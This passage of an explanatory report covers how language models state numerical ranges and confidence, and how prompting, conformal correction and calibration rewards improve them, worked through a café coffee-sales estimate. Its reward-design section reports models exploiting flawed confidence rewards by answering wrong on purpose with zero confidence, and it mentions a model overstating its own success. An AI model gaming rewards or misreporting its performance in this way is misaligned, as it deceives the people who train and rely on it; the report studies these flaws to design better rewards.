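| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage improved at every level, but the interval score at 90% got worse because the added penalty for wider intervals exceeded the reduction in the penalty for misses. Coverage rose by only five points as the target went from 90% to 99%.

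The 85% is surprisingly high, because token probabilities reflect the same spread as repeated sampling and should miss the same errors that all the samples share. The coarse scale may have helped, since an answer only had to match the correct power of ten. The researchers also describe flattening the probabilities by an amount chosen using questions with known answers, and it is unclear how much of the gain depended on this.

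The method also requires an answer that fits in one token, so it works for an exponent such as 7 but not for "51.9 million". The model has to answer without first writing out a calculation. Of the three commercial models in the study, only GPT-4o-mini gave access to enough token probabilities. Piskorz and colleagues avoid the single-token limit by reading percentiles from the model's internal state, but this requires access to the model itself.

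### When to ask the user first

A clarifying question is worthwhile if the user can answer it and the answer could change the estimate substantially. The width of the model's range gives a rough threshold for how large that change should be. For example, a model's 90% range might extend a factor of 2.23 on either side of its estimate and be perfectly calibrated for one meaning of the question, when the user intended another.

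| How far apart the two meanings put the total | Chance that the range contains what the user wanted |
|---|---|
| A factor of 1.2 | 88% |
| A factor of 1.5 | 79% |
| A factor of 2 | 59% |

With a range this wide, the model should probably ask which meaning is intended if the choice changes the estimate by a factor of at least about 1.5. It should ask whether petrol stations count, since that changes the coffee total by a factor of about three, but not whether the year has 365 or 366 days. If nobody can reply, the model can choose the most likely meaning, state it, and give the totals for the main alternatives. GPT-5.1's reply about Montreal did most of this.

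The wording of a question can matter a lot. In an experiment by Lorenz and Fritz, panels of models gave systematically different estimates from human experts on a question about ransomware. The panels' written reasons showed that the question was unclear about which conditions to assume, and the estimates were consistent after the researchers reworded it.

Giving the model relevant facts helps even more. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tasks in their cybersecurity tests, the correlations between predicted and true success rates were −0.22 and −0.40 on two of the task sets. With the names and descriptions included, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92. A user who has till records from even a few cafés should include them in the prompt.

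### A prompt for the café question

The left column below is a complete prompt. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the ranges it produces will probably still be too narrow. "Useful check" marks an instruction that makes the estimate easier to inspect but hasn't been shown in any study to improve calibration.

| Instruction | Support |
|---|---|
| Estimate how many cups of coffee the cafés in our city of one million people sold in 2025. Use the official city boundary. Include bakeries with seating, but leave out hotels, petrol stations and fast-food restaurants. | Tested on models, in one case: Lorenz and Fritz resolved a discrepancy by rewording an ambiguous question |
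| If anything I have left open could change the total by a factor of 1.5 or more, ask me about it and wait for my reply. | Useful check |
| Write the formula without numbers. Then give a low, middle and high value for each input, and either name its source or label it a guess. | Useful check, though small models became less accurate when they built totals from listed factors |
| Think of reasons why the total could be much lower than you expect, then give a number you are 95% sure it exceeds. Next, think of reasons why it could be much higher, and give a number you are 95% sure it stays below. | Human studies only, and separate conversations would be closer to what those studies tested |
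| Treat these two numbers as the ends of a 90% range. | Tested on models: naming 90% raised coverage for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Add the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, in millions of cups. | Tested on models: asking for percentiles gave the best calibration for GPT-4o, but not for o4-mini |
| The percentages should describe your uncertainty about the city's total, not how much cafés differ from one another. | Useful check: Renda and colleagues included a similar instruction but did not test its effect |
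| If the formula gives a different total from your 50th percentile, report both. Do not change the inputs to make them match. | Useful check |
| Name the two assumptions that affect the total most, and one finding that would put the true total outside your range. | Useful check, but a single answer misses many of the points on which a model's answers differ |

For an important decision, the user can run the prompt in five or more separate conversations and take the median of the 50th percentiles. Tests on models support this method. Taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound is a sensible precaution against ranges that are too narrow, but only theory supports it. The prompt does not tell the model to act as an expert statistician, because changing the system prompt made no important difference in the tests by Renda and colleagues.

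## Using questions with known answers to correct ranges and train models

Most models' ranges are still too narrow even with better prompts. A user can compare a model's ranges on past questions with the known answers to estimate how much too narrow they usually are, then widen new ranges accordingly. This doesn't change the model, but a developer can use similar questions to train it.

### Widening ranges by past misses

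Conformal prediction uses past questions with known answers to adjust ranges so that they reach a target coverage. Suppose a café chain knows last year's coffee sales in 19 cities and wants a 90% range for a twentieth. It can proceed as follows.

1. Ask the model for a 90% range for each of the 19 cities, with the same prompt as for the new one.
2. Calculate the miss for each range. This is the larger of two ratios, the lower bound divided by the true value and the true value divided by the upper bound.
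3. Sort the 19 misses from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply the target by one more than the number of past questions, and round up if necessary. Here, 0.9 × 20 = 18.
5. Take the 18th smallest miss. Divide the new range's lower bound by it and multiply the upper bound by it.

For a range of 30 to 60 million cups, the miss is 1.5 if the true value is 90 million and 0.83 if it is 50 million. A miss above 1 means the true value is outside the range.

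Suppose 11 of the 19 ranges contain the truth and the other eight have misses of 1.05, 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 4. The 18th smallest miss is 1.5, so if the model's range for the new city is 35 to 78 million cups, the corrected range is 23 to 117 million. The same steps would narrow an underconfident model's ranges, because its 18th smallest miss would be below 1.

If the new city is like the others, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 cities' misses. It therefore has an 18 in 20 (90%) chance of being one of the 18 smallest, and in all those cases a range corrected with the 18th miss contains the truth. Using the 17th miss would guarantee only 85%. The argument doesn't depend on how the model produced its ranges or on the shape of its errors.

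Higher targets need more past questions, at least 19 for a 95% target and at least 99 for a 99% target. With fewer, even correcting the range by the largest past miss doesn't guarantee the target.

### Adding a fixed amount or scaling each range

Epstein and colleagues applied this method to the Fermi problems on which small models had done badly. The models had given their bounds as powers of ten, so the researchers adjusted the exponent at each end by the same amount, which multiplies or divides the bound by a fixed factor. After the correction, every model's coverage was close to the target, and their interval scores, for which lower is better, improved.

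| Requested coverage | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Small Grok model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 → 20.8 | 31.0 → 21.6 | 28.9 → 23.3 |
| 95% | 55.6 → 42.7 | 63.7 → 43.6 | 59.3 → 42.6 |
| 99% | 237.6 → 109.0 | 321.9 → 122.2 | 318.6 → 125.3 |

The average improvement was 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. Since the score penalises width, the corrected ranges must have avoided enough misses to outweigh the penalty for being wider. For GPT-4o-mini, the corrected ranges also scored better than ranges built from token probabilities at all three levels.

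Hobor and colleagues instead scaled the correction to each range. They divided the error of each past estimate by the width of its range and took a high value from the sorted results as a multiplier. They then extended each new range to that many times its original width on either side of the estimate. Adding one fixed amount to every range would have made no sense because their questions mixed percentages with salaries in the thousands.

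The two corrections affect narrow ranges very differently. In the table below, the first moves each bound by a factor of 1.5, and the second doubles each range's width on a logarithmic scale.

| Model's range | Fixed factor | Scaled to width |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee sales, 35–78 million cups | 23–117 million | 23–116 million |
| Residents, 0.98–1.02 million | 0.65–1.53 million | 0.96–1.04 million |

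Scaling is better if the model gives narrower ranges for quantities it knows well, but the fixed factor is safer if a range's width says little about how well the model knows the quantity. Scaling also cannot widen a range of zero width, which the Fermi prompt allowed when a model was sure of the power of ten. Neither study tried both corrections on the same questions.

Before correction, the 95% ranges in the study by Hobor and colleagues contained the truth 9–44% of the time. After correction, coverage was near 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and subject. The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5, and the researchers describe the corrected ranges as two to five times as wide. Their formula actually makes the ranges four to ten times as wide, because with a multiplier of 2, the corrected range extends two original widths on each side of the estimate.

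They used 30% of the answers in each group, at most 30 questions, to set the correction and tested it on the rest. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the rule selects the largest of the 30 scaled errors, so one unusually bad answer determined the width of every range in the group. They recommend at least 15 past questions, but a 95% guarantee requires at least 19.

The correction can also produce impossible values because it uses the ordinary scale. For an estimate of 52 million cups with a range of 35 to 78 million, a multiplier of 2 gives a range of −34 to 138 million.

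### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only if the new question resembles the old ones. If the café chain's 19 cities are all capitals and the new one is a small industrial town, the model's errors may be much larger than before. The old misses also no longer apply if you change the prompt or switch to a newer model.

A model's errors on past questions may also be a poor guide to its errors on unmeasured quantities, because questions with known answers cover only quantities that somebody has measured. If the 19 cities publish their coffee sales, the model may have read the figures, and its small errors would then be weak evidence of its accuracy for a city with no sales data. Unpublished sales records would make a better test.

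Coverage is also an average over questions, so the chain's corrected ranges could meet the 90% target and still be too wide for large cities and too narrow for small ones. Correcting each group separately solves this, but each group needs enough past questions.

Luck in the choice of past questions matters too. The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 cities that the chain might have had. With an unlucky set, in which the model happened to do well, the correction will be too small. Coverage falls below 80% if at least 18 of the 19 misses come from the smallest 80% of all possible misses, which has a probability of

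0.8¹⁹ + 19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 = 0.08

So there is an 8% chance that the chain's "90%" ranges will contain the true answer less than 80% of the time. With 199 past questions, coverage would usually be within about 4 percentage points of the 90% target.

The correction widens the range but leaves the central estimate unchanged. If the new city's cafés really sell 15 million cups, the estimate of 52 million is still just as wrong, and the wider range of 23 to 117 million still misses the true figure. If a model's estimates are usually too low, as they were for the health survey questions, most of the answers its ranges miss will be above them. Moving both ends equally then adds unnecessary width at the low end. The user could instead rank the misses above and below the ranges separately and correct each end by its own amount, or use the past questions to correct the estimates first.

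### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can change what the model writes in the first place. Grading answers only as right or wrong gives a model no reason to admit doubt, so Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a grade for confidence. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer and its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. It then receives

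reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule for probabilities.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the expected reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

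That second property is easy to lose. A model could get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Under RLCR this earns zero reward, and an honest attempt never has a lower expected reward. But if the squared term counted double, an honest attempt would have an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model would earn more on those questions by answering wrong on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards have this loophole and shows that models can exploit it on realistic datasets.

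The logarithmic score has the same weakness when a developer adds it to a reward for correctness. An answer needs about a 65% chance of being right before it earns more reward on average than a deliberately wrong one. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown mix of five options and predicted the next draw. With the logarithmic reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. With the Brier reward, it was right 34% of the time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic reward did only slightly worse than the Brier reward.

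The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to give the model good reason for doubt on many of them. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The RLCR model was right 62.1% of the time with a calibration error of 3 percentage points, compared with 63.0% and 37 points for a model trained only for correctness.

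Changing the reward improved calibration much more than changing the prompt. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model had an error of 9 points even without writing such an analysis.

However, RLCR rewards calibrated confidence in an answer, not a well-chosen width for a range. A developer could adapt it by counting an estimate as correct if it is within a factor of two of the truth. "52 million cups, 70% confident" would then mean a 70% chance that the true number is between 26 and 104 million. But the model could vary only the probability, because every range would span the same factor. Damani and colleagues did not test this adaptation.

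### Scoring a set of guesses together

Another approach rewards the spread of a model's repeated answers. If training scores each guess by its squared error, any scatter is a cost, so the model learns to give nearly the same number every time. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead score all the guesses for a question together, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole distribution with the true value. For K guesses x₁ to x_K and a true value y, the set's score is

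R = −(average of |xₖ − y|) + ½ × (average of |xₖ − xⱼ| over all K² pairs)

Higher scores are better here. The first part rewards guesses that are close to the truth, and the second rewards guesses that differ from each other. The K² pairs include each guess paired with itself, which contributes zero.

To decide which guesses to encourage, the method removes each in turn and checks how much the score falls. Suppose the guesses are 3, 4 and 8 and the truth is 5. The distances from the truth are 2, 1 and 3, which average 2. The distances between guesses are 1, 5 and 4, and each counts twice among the nine pairs, so their average is 20/9. The set's score is

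R = −2 + ½ × 20/9 = −0.89

| Guess | Its squared error | Set's score without it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | −1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 9 | −1.25 | 0.36 |

Squared error makes 8 the worst guess. The new measure gives 8 as much credit as 4, because 8 is the only guess above the truth. It gives 3 the least credit, because 4 is also below the truth and is closer to it. The training algorithm reinforces guesses that score above the average for their set, so it would reinforce 4 and 8 under the new measure, but 3 and 4 under squared error.

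The reward favours spread-out guesses only while the model can't determine the answer. Each training question has one true answer, and the model gets the best possible score, zero, when every guess equals that answer.

Park and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on five tasks, with 12 guesses per question. Two tasks involved predicting how long a program takes to run and how much memory it uses, given only its code. The other three involved predicting properties of molecules from their chemical formulas written as text. The table compares the new reward with a squared-error reward and with training the model to reproduce the correct number as text.

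| Task | Measure | Reproducing answers | Squared error | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Memory use | Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Energy of dissolving in water | Error (lower is better) | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.36 |
| Preference for oil over water | Error (lower is better) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
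| Solubility | Error (lower is better) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Each final prediction is the average of 32 guesses, so errors above and below the true value can partly cancel. This may be why rewarding a useful spread of guesses also made the predictions more accurate.

Calibration improved more than accuracy. Averaged over the five tasks, the coverage of 90% ranges differed from 90% by 3 percentage points with the new reward, 15 with reproduced answers and 42 with the squared-error reward. But the researchers first rescaled every method's spread in a separate recalibration step, so these figures do not describe the model's raw guesses.

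The raw guesses were still too close together on at least one task. For running time, the truth lay between the lowest and highest guesses on 53.6% of questions with the new reward, up from 37.7% with squared error. If the truth and the 12 guesses all came from the same distribution, the truth would lie between the lowest and highest guesses 11 times in 13, or about 85% of the time.

A reader would also have to ask the same question many times to see this spread. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. On a set of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses each, the replies contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Three separate replies from a model trained with RLCR to give one answer contained 0.65 and used almost three times as much text. But the first answer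 in each three-answer reply was less accurate than the single-answer model's, at 43% against 55%.

The confidences were well calibrated on the medical cases but not on the questions with missing paragraphs. On those questions, the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among its three answers less than 30% of the time. Dividing 100% among coffee estimates of 15, 45 and 55 million cups would be a similar mistake, because it would leave no probability for other values.

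### Training on written ranges

The most direct approach would be to train a model to write ranges, using the interval score as the reward. Nobody appears to have published an attempt at this for open-ended estimates such as coffee sales, although several projects have tried parts of it.

*Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a reward that combines the interval score with coverage and width, but for a model that reads tables of data, not a language model. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes a CRPS reward for a language model that assigns probabilities to seven bands of program speed. In *From Critic to Confidence* (2026), the model predicts a single number, and the confidence comes from a "critic" that learns during training to predict how good each answer will be. Park and colleagues also used quantile loss, which scores one bound at a time, to train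 a separate output component, but that component predicted running times and molecular properties less accurately than their own method.

The closest match is *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI agents, partway through a task, for lower and upper bounds on the resources they still needed, such as tokens. Across five models not trained for this, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ranges contained the true figure between 0% and about 50% of the time, depending on the model and the task. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, first on examples and then with rewards. It became much better at judging whether a task was still achievable, but its ranges contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

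This is weak evidence that calibrated ranges are hard to learn, because the study did not set a target such as 90% coverage. Its score for a range that contains the truth is

1 − (width of the range / true value)

with a minimum of zero, and a range that misses also gets zero. By this measure, a range of 23 to 116 million cups would earn nothing if the truth were 52 million, even if it were a perfectly calibrated 90% range. A model trained towards such a score would learn to give narrow ranges and accept frequent misses. The interval score avoids this, since its penalty for a miss depends on the stated probability.

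Ranges should also be harder to game than confidence in an answer. Under a flawed confidence reward, a model can raise its score by giving a deliberately wrong answer, because it chooses the answer it then rates. With a range, the true value is fixed, so a deliberately bad range only lowers the score. Forecasts of whether an event will happen have the same advantage. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports training one model on the Brier score and another on the logarithmic score, then testing them on 965 new questions. The model trained on the logarithmic score had the lower calibration error and showed no sign of the collapse seen in the guessing game. For estimates, the developer would still have to fix the definition, or the model could learn to choose whichever meaning of "café" was easiest to estimate.

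### New subjects

A conformal correction has to be recalculated for each new subject, but what a model learns in training might apply to other subjects too. Damani and colleagues tested this by training models on one subject and measuring their calibration on five or six others, including trivia and science questions. Each cell gives the calibration error, in percentage points, after training for correctness alone and after RLCR.

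| Model and training subject | Same subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions on several paragraphs | 37 → 3 | 46 → 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 26 → 10 | 49 → 25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, questions on several paragraphs | 38 → 9 | 48 → 20 |
| Qwen3-8B, questions on several paragraphs | 36 → 23 | 29 → 17 |

On other subjects, RLCR cut the error by roughly 40–60%, and all four models were better calibrated than before any of this training. But an error of around 20 points is still too large for their stated confidence to be a safe guide. A model with that error might be right 60% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

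A model can also look well calibrated on average by chance. The first correctness-trained model stated 85–100% confidence on almost everything. It was right about 90% of the time on one set of common-sense questions, so it looked well calibrated there even though its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Training on a narrow subject can also reduce accuracy on other subjects. One version of the mathematics model was trained on worked examples before RLCR. It had the lowest calibration error on other subjects, at 18 points, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only for correctness. The researchers found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

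There is no comparable evidence for numerical ranges. Park and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same task, so their results don't show whether a model that learns to spread its guesses about running times would do the same for coffee sales. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a forecasting model trained on tens of thousands of questions made from news stories, and note that nobody has tested whether its skill carries over to expert tournaments or bets with real money.

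These training experiments used small open models, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a leading chatbot would gain or whether developers already train their products this way. Users can't add such training to a commercial chatbot, but they can correct its ranges if they have enough past questions with known answers. A trained model also still needs this correction if its ranges are too narrow on a new subject. If training has made its ranges wider where its errors are larger, the corrected ranges can be narrower on average at the same coverage.

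## Writing an estimate that a reader can use

A model's corrected range of 23–117 million cups may accurately reflect its uncertainty, but a café owner could reasonably ask what use it is. People who make estimates face the same problem, and often respond by giving narrower ranges than their knowledge justifies.

### Why people prefer narrow ranges

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster describe an experiment from their earlier paper *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*. They showed people two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", told them that the correct number was 159, and asked which estimate was better. About 90% chose "140–150", although only the wider range contains 159.

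Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by comparing the error with the width of the range:

normalised error = |t − m| / g

Here t is the true answer, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. The normalised error is 14/10 = 1.4 for the narrow range and 16/250 = 0.06 for the wide one. The wide range is far better by this measure, so people must have preferred the narrow one because it was more informative.

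People seem to make the same trade-off when they give estimates. Yaniv and Foster put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. One group answered as if a friend had asked, and chose how coarse each answer should be. Another gave 95% ranges, and the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. Their ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. Asking for 95% ranges did not produce significantly wider ones. The typical person in the 95% group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. Widened that much, a range of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States becomes −280 to 740 million.

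The ranges were still informative, because people gave wider ranges when their errors were larger (average correlations were 0.71 to 0.82), and the typical error was about equal to the width of the range. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest treating such a range as a guide to the size of the error, rather than as limits that almost certainly contain the truth. Mandelkern and a co-author similarly argue that a narrow range can be a sensible compromise between being right and being informative, rather than a sign of overconfidence.

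This is a fair defence of answering "4 to 5 hours" when a friend asks how long a journey takes, but not of a range labelled "90%", because the reader has no reason to suspect that the percentage means something else.

Yaniv and Foster also point out that listeners can judge at once whether an estimate is informative, but often learn only later whether it was accurate. The same could happen when people rate chatbots' answers for training. A rater can see immediately that "50 to 54 million cups" is more specific than "23 to 117 million", but has no sales records to check either range against.

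Sometimes a person knows too little to give any range that is both reliable and useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave an informative answer they had little confidence in, even when they could give a coarser one. If "don't know" was an option, they could use it to avoid choosing between reliability and usefulness.

### The case for a single figure

Many decisions require a single number. Suppose a wholesaler supplies disposable cups to all the city's cafés, and each coffee uses one. The model's estimate for cafés alone was 16 million coffees a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 38 million, but the wholesaler has to choose one quantity to order.

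However, the best number to order depends on the range. If running short of a cup costs four times as much as having one left over, another cup is worth ordering as long as

4 × P(sales exceed the order) > 1 × P(sales do not exceed the order)

The wholesaler should keep increasing the order until the chance of running short falls to 20%. That is the 80th percentile of the estimate, or about 25 million if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If leftovers are the costlier mistake by the same ratio, the best order is the 20th percentile, or about 10 million. Someone who knew only the central figure of 16 million could not work out either order.

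A wide range can be useful even when it doesn't settle the question. Suppose the city has 600 cafés and a new one must sell 90,000 cups a year to cover its costs. If total sales are 16 million cups, the average café sells about 27,000, and the owner might drop the plan. At 6 million the average is only 10,000, a ninth of the target, but at 38 million it is about 63,000, which makes the target ambitious but perhaps achievable. The range gives the owner a reason to look for better data before deciding.

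Constant hedging is a more serious problem. If a model adds "this is only a rough estimate" to every figure, readers can't tell that its estimate of a city's population may be accurate to within 2%, while its estimate of coffee sales may be off by more than a factor of two. This is a good argument against stock warnings but not against ranges, because "0.98 to 1.02 million residents" and "6 to 38 million cups" clearly differ in certainty.

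Rounding an estimate to "about 15 million" doesn't tell the reader how uncertain it is, because people don't always mean round numbers as approximations. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, considers someone who guesses offhand that there is a 12% chance of the UN declaring a famine, and who is tempted to say "10%" to sound less sure. Lewis instead recommends giving the best number and adding how resilient it is, meaning how far new evidence would be likely to move it.

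Giving the central figure and then the range addresses most of these objections. Readers who need one number can use the central figure, and others can see from the range how much to rely on it.

### How readers judge a model's confidence

Readers are poor at judging from a model's ordinary wording whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice and trivia questions to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and calculated the models' confidence from token probabilities. Then 122 participants read the answers and explanations, without seeing the probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

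The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities gave 75–78%, but the participants' estimates gave 59–60%. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers began answers with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", and participants' confidence changed accordingly. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long list of assumptions could likewise make a coffee estimate more convincing without helping readers judge it.

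Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. Participants judged the models' accuracy better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants overruled a model, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model was right on 39%. A warning about uncertainty is therefore more useful if it comes with a way to find out more.

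A model's text also has to convey doubts that people often show in other ways. Danny Oppenheimer, a decision researcher interviewed in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, notes that a listener may notice a person's furrowed brow or slow reply but has fewer such cues from a chatbot. Asking the model afterwards how well it did may not help. In one test by Oppenheimer and colleagues, Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, then estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

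Ranges may make readers trust an answer less. Most people in the UN experiment preferred the narrow range, and volunteers in the adviser experiment preferred advisers who gave more precise figures. Steyvers and colleagues found that "I am not sure" sharply lowered confidence in a model's answer. None of these experiments measured trust in numerical ranges from an AI, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a coffee estimate. Some loss of trust is desirable, since people trusted the models too much on the multiple-choice questions, but it does harm if readers reject an accurate estimate with a realistic range in favour of a worse one without a range.

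### What "likely" means

Readers may misjudge the probability if a model writes only that sales are "likely" to be in some range. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for a probability of 80% while a reader takes it to mean about 65%.

The measurements behind this example come from *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), which compared the probabilities that models gave for 17 words and phrases with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 percentage points away from people's, and its answers differed significantly from theirs for 12 of the 17. The medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

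Newer models seem closer to people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The gap for "likely" was therefore smaller than the 15 points found for GPT-4, although the two studies compared models with different surveys of people.

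Petridis and colleagues also gave models a probability, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked what probability the word meant. GPT-5.5's answer differed from the original probability by 4.5 percentage points on average. Llama 3 8B's differed by almost 28 points, which is worse than the 25 points expected from answering "50" every time. These tests measure what models take words to mean, not how often the events they call "likely" happen.

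Misunderstanding a word can considerably change the range a reader infers. Suppose a model writes that cafés "likely" sell 8 to 31 million cups and means 80%, which is consistent with its 90% range of 6 to 38 million. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 65% would infer a 90% range of about 5 to 54 million. This wider range might be closer to the truth, since models' ranges are usually too narrow, but only by luck. The model can avoid the ambiguity by writing "80%" instead of "likely".

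### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that Claude "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also calls for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning. A model can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. If it were sure of "50 to 54 million cups" and said so, it would be reporting its confidence faithfully, but it would be badly calibrated if such ranges were usually wrong.

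Askell and Carlsmith also object to excessive caution. They use the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people. A range made uselessly wide just to avoid being wrong would have much the same fault. Their section on honesty has no rule for numerical estimates, but in it they ask Claude to volunteer information the user would want. This could reasonably include the main assumption behind a figure.

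OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the Model Spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model "is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The 2025 version had more specific guidelines, including "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). The new version drops most of the detailed style guidance, but in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the two versions similar in practice. These principles apply to estimates, but none specifies when a number needs a range or how often the range should contain the true value.

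OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic promises to report departures from its constitution in documents such as system cards. Both have also measured compliance to some extent. OpenAI announced early results for the 2025 version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. A third party's notes on *Claude’s Constitution* describe an Anthropic evaluation of adherence that lists calibration as part of honesty.

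Outside researchers' coverage tests are more informative about a model's ranges than a general honesty score, which does not show whether 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time. In those tests, most models' ranges were too narrow.

### Three answers about coffee

How to improve on the answer "51.9 million" depends on what the user will do with the estimate. The versions below start from the estimate for cafés alone, which was 16 million cups with a 90% range of 6 to 38 million. That range is probably too narrow, because even the model with the best coverage in the news test needed ranges about 1.3 times as wide. Widening the café range by the same factor on a logarithmic scale gives 5 to 50 million cups. This is a reasonable start, but a correction based on the model's own past estimates of café sales would be better.

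Suppose someone asks out of curiosity how many coffees the city's cafés sell. The model could answer:

> The estimate for cafés alone is around 15 million cups a year, though half or twice that wouldn't be surprising. Including petrol stations and fast-food counters, it would be more like 50 million.

Nobody will calculate with this figure, so 15 million is as useful as 16 million, and it is easier to remember. The range is in plain words, without an exact probability, because no decision depends on it. (With the wider range, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true number is between 7.5 million and 30 million.) The only assumption in the answer is the definition, which changes the total by a factor of about three. Giving the total under the other definition as well makes that choice harder to overlook. This matters because specialists working with an AI agent usually adopted the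 options it favoured.

For a business plan, the answer needs more detail:

> I estimate about 16 million cups of coffee for 2025, with a 90% range of 5 to 50 million. This covers cafés within the official city boundary, but not petrol stations or fast-food restaurants. The calculation is 1,000,000 residents × 50% who buy coffee out × 2 cups each a week × 52 weeks × 30% bought in cafés. The 50%, the 2 cups and the 30% are guesses. The number of cups a week matters most, since one would give 8 million and four would give 31 million. The guesses alone gave a range of 6 to 38 million, which I widened because such ranges are usually too narrow. I wouldn't rely on this estimate without sales records from several cafés and a count of cafés from the city's business register.

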